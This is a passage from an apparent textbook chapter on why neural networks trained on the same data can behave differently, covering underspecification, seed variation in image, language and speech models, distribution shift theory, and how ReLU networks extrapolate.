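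Networks don't always rely on the feature that a person would call simplest. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning* (2021), Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues divided the photographs in CIFAR-10 into two classes and added a channel that let a linear classifier separate the classes perfectly. A plain feedforward network always used the added channel. Two convolutional networks used it only when its pattern lay along directions to which their outputs were sensitive before training. Otherwise they used the photographs, although this required a more complicated function and gave lower test accuracy. The features that are simple for a network therefore depend on its architecture.

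### Tasks that suit a different preference

If the preference comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change which tasks a network does well on. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the current activation function, and an outer loop then adjusted the heights of the points to improve the network's performance on validation data.

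For classifying small images, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU became a smooth version of it that is already widely used. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU partly by optimising for tasks like this. When the network had to output the class as a single number instead of ten scores, the learned activations were clearly better. They also produced more complex functions, as measured by how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

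The results on 16 tables of real-world data were similar. Plain ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and simple functions did best on some.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images that combined a digit with a photograph. With ReLU, the networks used the digits as a shortcut, and their accuracy on the photographs alone was no better than chance. A different activation weakened this shortcut by making the networks rely more on the photographs, but after enough training they relied mainly on the digits again.

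The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic tasks of the kind used to study grokking. A single activation function learned on all of them raised average test accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. On addition modulo 27, networks with an activation learned for that task converged about ten times as fast, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared.

Teney and colleagues attribute these gains to overcoming a preference for simple functions that doesn't suit the tasks. But they fitted each activation to its task, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of weakening the preference. They used small feedforward networks, and they still regard the preference as very effective on average. The gain on modular addition may also have another explanation. The activation learned for that task looks like a sine wave, and addition that wraps around is complicated to build from straight lines but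 simple to build from waves. The new activation may therefore have changed which functions are simple for the network, while the network still preferred simple ones.

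## Do two networks trained on the same data learn the same function?

Changing the activation changes which functions a network tends to learn, but even with a fixed architecture, dataset and training procedure, the result depends on the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Engineers usually pick one seed arbitrarily and train once. Networks trained from two seeds that give the same test error are often roughly interchangeable on inputs like the training data, but they can behave very differently on other inputs.

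### Equal risk, different predictions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) start from the set of functions that are nearly the best possible on the training distribution. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, we can write this set as

$$F^*=\{f\in F:\ R(f)\le \min_{g\in F}R(g)+\varepsilon\}.$$

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of $F^*$. This is harmful when those members have different risks under some other distribution, because a test set drawn from the training distribution won't reveal the difference. Underdetermination is a weaker condition, since it requires only that many functions fit the training examples. Most of the $2^{64}$ functions that fit 64 of the 7-bit strings would fail an ordinary test, so they don't belong to $F^*$.

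One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $\tau$ that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/\tau$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The share of people infected at the peak, $1-(1+\ln\beta\tau)/(\beta\tau)$, depends on the product $\beta\tau$.

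| $\beta$ | $\tau$ | Early growth rate per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.3 | 58% |

More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between these settings. D'Amour and colleagues varied the initial value of $\tau$ and showed that gradient descent returns one setting or the other depending on where it starts.

### When the data reward the wrong feature

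Underspecification differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which using a feature the designers didn't want lowers the risk on the training distribution. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may carry information that isn't visible in the lesion itself, in which case the best predictor on those photographs uses them, and training on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't stop the network from relying on them. If the problem were underspecified instead, a network that ignored the marks would do equally well on the training distribution, and training could have produced it.

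Repeated runs help to distinguish the two cases. A structural failure should appear in every well-trained network, whereas underspecification can make some runs fail and others succeed. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the data allow only one solution, because a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same one. All four of Shah and colleagues' image networks, for example, relied on the digit and not on the vehicle, even though the data allowed either.

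### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing little except the random seed, and confirmed that the test errors were nearly equal. They then compared the networks under altered conditions and checked whether the differences were large, systematic and unpredictable from the ordinary test error.

For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, on ImageNet, starting each copy from the same parameters, which had already been trained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

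| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet runs differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which runs would do best on pixelated ones. The runs differed much less on images with altered brightness, so the seed may matter for one kind of change and hardly at all for another.

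Networks with similar accuracy on the new images can also compute different functions. The ResNets' scores on ObjectNet differed by only a few tenths of a point, but two runs gave different labels to 51% of the images on average. On ordinary ImageNet they disagreed on 16%. Such disagreement on inputs from the training distribution is called *predictive multiplicity*. The 16% is lower than we would expect if the runs made independent mistakes. Each run errs on about 24% of the images, so one would be right and the other wrong on $2\times0.24\times0.76$, or about 36%.

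For the language experiments, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of two tasks, one of which was to rate the similarity of two sentences. All the networks did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured how much more similar each network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for many professions. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

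The other task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the stereotype in either task, which suggests that a network could rely less on gender without losing accuracy. Fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained BERT tended to behave similarly on the pronoun task, so some of the difference was already present before fine-tuning.

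Retraining with new seeds finds only the variation that changing the seed produces. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) looked for more variation by training several networks together and penalising them for responding to the same small changes in an input. On questions about photographs, they obtained three networks that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. They also proposed measuring underspecification by the size of the largest set of well-fitting functions in which every two disagree almost everywhere outside the training distribution. Taken literally, this measure doesn't work for yes/no labels, because at least two of any three yes/no functions agree on each input, so no set of three can qualify.

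### Why equal networks can have different weak spots

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed the kind of network in which Belkin and colleagues found double descent, with a fixed random first layer and the minimum-norm solution for the output weights. In the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples grow together in fixed proportions, any two random first layers give the same test error, but the two learned functions otherwise have almost nothing in common. Adding the same small, well-chosen shift to every input can triple one network's error while barely affecting the other's.

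A toy example shows how this can happen. Take 201 independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be $x_1$. Suppose that two networks have learned

$$f_A=x_1+0.05\,(x_2+\dots+x_{101}),\qquad f_B=x_1+0.05\,(x_{102}+\dots+x_{201}).$$

Both have a mean squared error of $100\times0.05^2=0.25$. Adding 0.14 to each of the inputs $x_2$ to $x_{101}$ moves the input vector by a distance of 1.4, about a tenth of its typical length. This raises the output of $f_A$ by 0.7 everywhere, so its error becomes $0.25+0.49=0.74$, while the error of $f_B$ stays at 0.25. Shifting the other hundred inputs instead would raise the error of $f_B$ and leave that of $f_A$ unchanged.

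The theorem and the toy example both use a shift chosen to hurt one particular network. Ordinary shifts, such as snow or a new camera, aren't chosen that way, so the analysis shows only that networks with equal test error can have very different weaknesses. We need experiments to learn how often ordinary shifts expose those weaknesses.

### One hundred fine-tuned BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) may have run the clearest such experiment in language, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pre-trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The network has to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier added on top.

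In MNLI, if the second sentence of a pair reuses the words of the first, it usually follows from the first, so a network can do well partly by checking for shared words. Another test, HANS, includes pairs where that check gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

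| Test | Lowest accuracy of 100 runs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs with the same words in a different arrangement and no implication | 5% | 55% |
| Of these, pairs with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

So MNLI accuracy, which varied by barely a point, was almost no help in predicting how a run would treat a swapped subject and object. Even the best run did only moderately better than guessing, so no seed produced a network that reliably detected the swap. Results on the other five main categories of HANS were reasonably consistent across runs. For instance, every run was at least 99% accurate on passives such as "the authors were supported by the tourists", which implies that the tourists supported the authors. But a network can also get these right by checking for shared words, so this agreement is weak evidence that the runs learned grammar.

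The runs may have reached two distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and others, who found that the runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs lie in a different low-loss region of parameter space from the runs that largely ignored word order.

Some of the difference between two runs' scores is chance, because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance error from real differences between runs, using a smaller and a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The smaller BERT's test error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated variation in its true error rate was only 0.21. For the larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so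 most of the variation was real. Choosing the smaller BERT's best seeds on validation data therefore helped very little, and the top 15% were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Chance error from a finite test set can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

### Word order or grammatical structure

Earlier experiments built the ambiguity into the training data on purpose. In 2018 McCoy and others trained small networks to turn English statements into questions, such as "the zebra can swim" into "can the zebra swim?" Two rules fit examples like this. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different results for "the zebra that can swim will eat":

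| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Can the zebra that swim will eat? |
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Will the zebra that can swim eat? |

The training set left out the examples that would have distinguished between the two rules. The researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types. McCoy and colleagues report that some types preferred the same rule in every run, while in others the networks strongly preferred one rule or the other depending on the seed. The seed therefore determined the preference only where the architecture didn't already favour one rule enough.

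They describe two more experiments from the same year. In one, 50 copies of a symbol-replacing network all scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on the most variable of the other tests ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. In the other, researchers trained 5,000 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to apply several lookup tables in succession. Most failed on new combinations of tables, but a few succeeded. Artificial training sets like these exaggerate the problem to some degree, because their designers removed the examples that would have shown which function to learn. But the 100 BERTs also varied, even though nobody designed MNLI to leave such examples out.

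### Speech recognition in 2026

The effect persists in much newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (September 2026) reported on a speech recogniser that combines an audio encoder with a language model of about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the part that connects the two, along with a small set of weights added to the language model, on 460 hours of audiobooks. All runs started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the data and through dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

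On held-out audiobook recordings, six runs with different seeds had word error rates (roughly, the number of mistaken words per hundred spoken) within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their rates spread over 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on this collection. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so the greater difficulty of Common Voice seems to explain only a minor part of the wider spread.

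The choice of seed also affected how fair the system appeared. In another test collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate of the ethnic groups, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The uncertainty interval that researchers normally calculate from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for variation between samples of recordings but not between runs. Enlarging a test set doesn't remove this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues nearly quadrupled their set of accented speech, the sampling uncertainty shrank ninefold, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

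They also varied how strongly the system compresses the audio, to compare the effect of a design choice with that of the seed. After training on 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it did so in only 6. But more data doesn't always reduce the variation between seeds, which had grown between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech. With a language model four times as large, three runs spread over 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. All the models came from one family, and the study covers only English and fine-tuning. With so few runs, the figure of 8.57 is a rough estimate that could change a lot with another six seeds.

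### Fifty pre-training runs

The results are more reassuring for language models trained from scratch. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pre-training runs, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All used the same 300-billion-token collection of text but differed in their starting parameters and the order of documents. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs of the same size, and the runs passed through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations also recovered grammatical information roughly equally well in every run.

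In two exceptions, both at the largest size, the training loss suddenly jumped and the final accuracy was lower. This instability is easier to deal with than the variation among the BERTs because it shows up in the ordinary loss and test scores.

The answers to individual questions agreed less well than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

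where $a$ is the fraction of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $c$ is the fraction expected by chance. At the end of training $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If there are four equally common answers, so that $c=0.25$, this means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two models with the same score can therefore get a fair number of different questions right.

### Runs that diverge while they improve

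Test answers are a coarse measure of agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' next-token distributions directly for five of the ten seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Training had four phases:

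| Training steps | What happens to the runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 | All predict nearly equal probabilities for every token |
| 16 to 256 | They become much more similar as they learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They diverge sharply as they begin to use the context |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more similar again, except for the smallest models |

The loss kept falling throughout, so during the third phase the runs moved closer to the true distribution while moving further from each other. For example, suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and both runs first give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence between the runs is 0, and each run's divergence from the truth is 0.51. If one run then moves to 0.7 and 0.3 and the other to 0.3 and 0.7, each run's divergence from the truth falls to 0.09, but the divergence between them rises to 0.34.

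Runs of larger models became similar again faster. Runs of the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had been at the start, despite predicting text far better. Runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they finished further apart than before training. These results don't establish that very large models would agree closely on almost everything, because the largest model here has only 410 million parameters and the comparison used fewer than 5,000 tokens of text similar to the training data.

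### Which behaviours repeat

Training runs on the same data usually match in overall accuracy, the timing of learning and predictions of common words, but they often differ in their answers to individual hard questions, their predictions of rare words and how much they rely on a shortcut. A plausible reason is that common cases contribute to the loss at almost every step, so training soon corrects a run that gets them wrong, whereas a rare construction may hardly affect the loss.

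Networks trained on the same data consistently learn basic grammar. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, constructed 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained three small language models on each, using different seeds. They tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence to an altered one. Accuracy on the order of verb and object averaged 100.0% over all 288 models. For the average to round to that figure, the models' shortfalls can total at most 14.4 percentage points, so every model must have scored above 85%. Accuracy averaged about 62% on the case marking of phrases like "John's destruction of the city" when they act as the subject of an intransitive verb. We can't tell from this average whether the models agreed, because they could all have been mediocre, or some could have learned the rule while others didn't.

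Different runs can also make the same mistakes. All 100 BERTs gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs. In some of these pairs the official label was arguably wrong, and in others the answer required counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. In still others, the two sentences shared many words but the first did not imply the second, and every run wrongly answered that it did, as a check for shared words would.

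## What can be relied on when the inputs come from a different distribution?

A held-out test estimates a network's error on new inputs from the training distribution. As the 100 BERTs showed, networks with almost equal scores on such a test can differ widely on other inputs. Most networks eventually receive inputs that are rare or absent in their training distribution, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner. To estimate the error on such inputs from the test result, we need assumptions about what has changed.

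### Kinds of distribution shift

We can describe a distribution by how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, and how likely each label is for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$. We can also describe it by how often each label occurs, $p(y)$, and how likely each input is for a given label, $p(x\mid y)$. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these parts changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
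|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | Wildlife cameras move to a new forest |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common but has the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | A harmless word becomes an insult |

Real shifts often combine these. A second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who label borderline cases differently.

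### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift we can sometimes calculate the new error exactly. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $D'$ the new one, with input probabilities $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$. The expected loss at a given input is the same under both, so only the weight of each input in the average changes:

$$R_{D'}(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}.$$

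The division works only if $p(x)>0$ wherever $p'(x)>0$, which means that every new kind of input must also occur in training.

Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs of kind A and 40% of inputs of kind B. If 99% of the inputs are A and 1% are B, its overall error rate is $0.99\times1\%+0.01\times40\%=1.39\%$. If the two kinds are equally common, its error rate is 20.5%.

The second figure, 20.5%, is harder to estimate from the first distribution. A test set of 10,000 examples contains only about 100 of kind B, so the measured 40% has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. In the even mix, each example of kind B has a weight of 50 and each example of kind A has a weight of about 0.5. The estimate of 20.5% therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the original mix.

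If kind B never occurred in training or testing, the network's error on it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The error on the even mix could then be anything from 0.5% to 50.5%, and more examples of kind A wouldn't narrow this range.

Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so in practice we weight groups of similar inputs instead of single inputs. We must then also assume that the new members of a group are about as difficult as the old ones.

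We can also weight the training loss so that errors on rare groups count more. But a network that fits every training example has a loss near zero under any weighting, so the weighted loss barely distinguishes between perfect fits. Weighting can still help if it changes which fit gradient descent reaches. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested a form of rebalancing on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Kumar first trained a network normally, then altered the training images slightly. The predictions flipped far more often for the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, because the network had fitted those images individually. Rebalancing the training with the examples detected this way raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.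 Both methods need some exceptions in the training data.

### A bound with an unknown term

If the new inputs don't all occur in training, we can still bound the error under a different assumption. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every yes/no function $f$ in a family $H$ satisfies

$$R_{D'}(f)\le R_D(f)+\tfrac12\,d(D,D')+\lambda.$$

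The distance $d$ compares how often two functions in the family disagree under the two distributions, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error of any single function:

$$d(D,D')=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_D[h\ne h']-\Pr_{D'}[h\ne h']\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big(R_D(h)+R_{D'}(h)\big).$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $f$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_{D'}(f)\le R_{D'}(h^*)+\Pr_{D'}[f\ne h^*]$. Switching from $D'$ to $D$ changes the probability of disagreement by at most $\tfrac12d$. Under $D$, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_D[f\ne h^*]\le R_D(f)+R_D(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

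The distance depends only on inputs, so we can estimate it without labels if the family has limited capacity and the samples are large. Roughly, we train a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones, and high accuracy means a large distance. But $\lambda$ includes $R_{D'}(h)$, the error on the new distribution, which we can't measure without labels for new inputs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example which shows that no algorithm can get around this. Suppose the training inputs are the first 1,000 odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the first 1,000 even numbers, starting from 0. The family contains the rules that assign 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The rule that always outputs 0 makes no training errors. Since odd and even numbers alternate, $\tfrac12d$ is only 0.001.

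| True label of the even numbers | $\lambda$ | Error of "always 0" on the new inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows have the same training data and the same unlabelled new inputs, so no calculation on these data can tell them apart. Covariate shift holds in both because no number occurs in both distributions, so none changes its label. The paper proves more generally that covariate shift with a small distance does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small $\lambda$. It also gives pairs of problems that look the same to the learner, but reweighting the training data greatly helps in one and does great harm in the other.

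The distance is also a problem for large networks. The 128-unit network can compute every yes/no function of 7 bits, including two that disagree on all the training strings and agree on all the others. If the new inputs never occur in training, $\tfrac12d$ is therefore 1 and the bound is useless.

### ReLU networks far from the data

The architecture constrains a network's outputs even where there are no data. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes

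$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx+b_j).$$

A unit with $w_j\neq0$ bends only at $x=-b_j/w_j$. To the right of the last bend, each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $w_jx+b_j$, and it stays that way. So

$$f(x)=\Big(c+\sum_{j\text{ on}}a_jb_j\Big)+x\sum_{j\text{ on}}a_jw_j,$$

which is a straight line. The same argument works on the left. In a deeper network, each unit receives a sum of functions made of finitely many straight pieces. Such a sum also has finitely many pieces, and applying ReLU adds at most one bend to each. There is therefore always a last bend, at any depth. With several inputs, the result holds along every straight line through the input space, because the network restricted to that line has a single input.

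The approximation of $x^2$ without its last two units, for example, has a slope of 1.75 beyond $x=1$. At $x=10$ it outputs 16.75, while the target is 100. Other families of functions extrapolate differently. The earlier cubic, for instance, fell to −3.5 at $x=4$.

The proof doesn't show where the last bend in the network's output is. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of trained networks become nearly linear as soon as the inputs leave the range of the data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside that range, along directions away from the origin, always explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved, for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, that the slope approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/t$ at distance $t$.

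So these networks can extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear in each direction. In the experiments they failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

A network can extrapolate even a linear target wrongly if its training inputs miss some directions. If the target is $2x$ and all training inputs are positive, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ fits perfectly, but at $x=-3$ it outputs 0 instead of −6. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their idealised networks learn a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input coordinates to one sign or held one constant, the errors became much larger. They suggest that shortcuts cause trouble for a related reason. If camels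 appear only in deserts, the training data don't cover the direction in which the animal changes but the background stays the same.

Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other targets. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other. A GELU network can still grow in both directions if it has units with both positive and negative incoming weights, because changing the sign of the weight mirrors the unit's output. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

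Linear extrapolation can also make a classifier very confident. If the scores of two classes differ by $0.5t$ at distance $t$, the softmax probability of the leading class is 73% at $t=2$, 99.3% at $t=10$ and 99.995% at $t=20$, whether or not the input belongs to either class.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

For photographs and text, researchers have often measured the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input,

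$$c^*=\arg\min_c\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(c,y_i).$$

For squared error, $c^*$ is the average label. For cross-entropy, it is the list of class frequencies, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards predicting 10% for each.

They tested this with eight datasets, three losses, and both image and text networks. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's outputs were to $c^*$. Some networks predicted both a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance grew on unusual inputs, so the effect isn't just that all outputs shrink.

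Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a small set of directions that training inputs produce. Signals from unusual inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the constants added in each layer determine more of the output. In the trained networks, these constants alone gave an output close to $c^*$.

A linear example shows how this is compatible with confident extrapolation. Take the weights $(1,2)$, which we got earlier by training on the single input $(1,2)$, and add a constant $b$. The inputs $(2,-1)$ and $(100,200)$ are both unfamiliar. The first is perpendicular to the weights, so the output is just $b$, while the second gives $500+b$. Rotating or blurring a photograph is more like the first change, and scaling up an input is the second. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues therefore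 limits the length of the inputs.

Designers can use the drift by choosing a loss for which $c^*$ is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is $0.1-3.6=-3.5$, so a network that outputs the averages will abstain. This worked well in their tests, but they say they don't yet know exactly when the drift will occur. The method failed on adversarial inputs, which someone alters to cause errors. It also offers little protection when a familiar shortcut appears in a new combination, such as a handwritten 0 above a truck, if the shortcut still produces a strong signal.

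### Rebuilding a test set

Small changes in distribution are more common in practice than extreme ones, and they can still have a large effect. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by drawing images from the same sources and following the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Every network they tested did worse on the new images. The table gives the accuracy of some of these networks in percent.

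| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Chance can't explain these drops, since with 10,000 new ImageNet images the sampling error is about one point. Another suspect was the repeated use of the old test sets. Researchers had spent years keeping whatever improved the scores on them, so some of the progress might have been specific to those images. In that case the newer networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On ImageNet, the accuracies were close to

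$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{original}-20.2\%,$$

and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images from their pool, the networks recovered almost exactly their original accuracies.

The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell by 10.7 points on a new test set carefully built to reproduce the original distribution, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. An engineer could still have used the old test set to choose the best network, though not to predict its accuracy on the new one.

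### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar regularities under larger shifts. They trained over 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Before plotting the accuracies, they applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

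| Training data | Shifted data | Variance explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with random pixel noise | 44% |

Nearest-neighbour methods and other non-neural classifiers lay on the same lines as deep networks in several tests. Changing the training set size or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

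A small calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also move the mean in a random direction. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so we can ignore it, and

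$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac\alpha\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% become about 72%, 82% and 95%.

This requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier and the noise to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition with the noisy CIFAR-10 images. When they gave the added noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the variance explained rose from 44% to 93%.

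On Camelyon17, where networks detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy on the hospitals used in training did not usefully predict accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Where the relation reverses

Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Suppose again that $y$ is 1 or −1. An object feature $x_1$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and so does a background feature $x_2$, with independent noise. In the new distribution the backgrounds are swapped, so $x_2$ equals $-y$ plus noise. A model that predicts $(1-a)x_1+ax_2$ has these squared errors:

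| Weight $a$ on the background | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the training distribution | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Error after the swap | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Both errors fall as $a$ increases to $\tfrac16$, because averaging two features reduces the noise. Beyond that, reducing the error on the training distribution further increases the error on the new distribution, so choosing the model with the best ordinary test score selects the one of the four that does worst on the new distribution.

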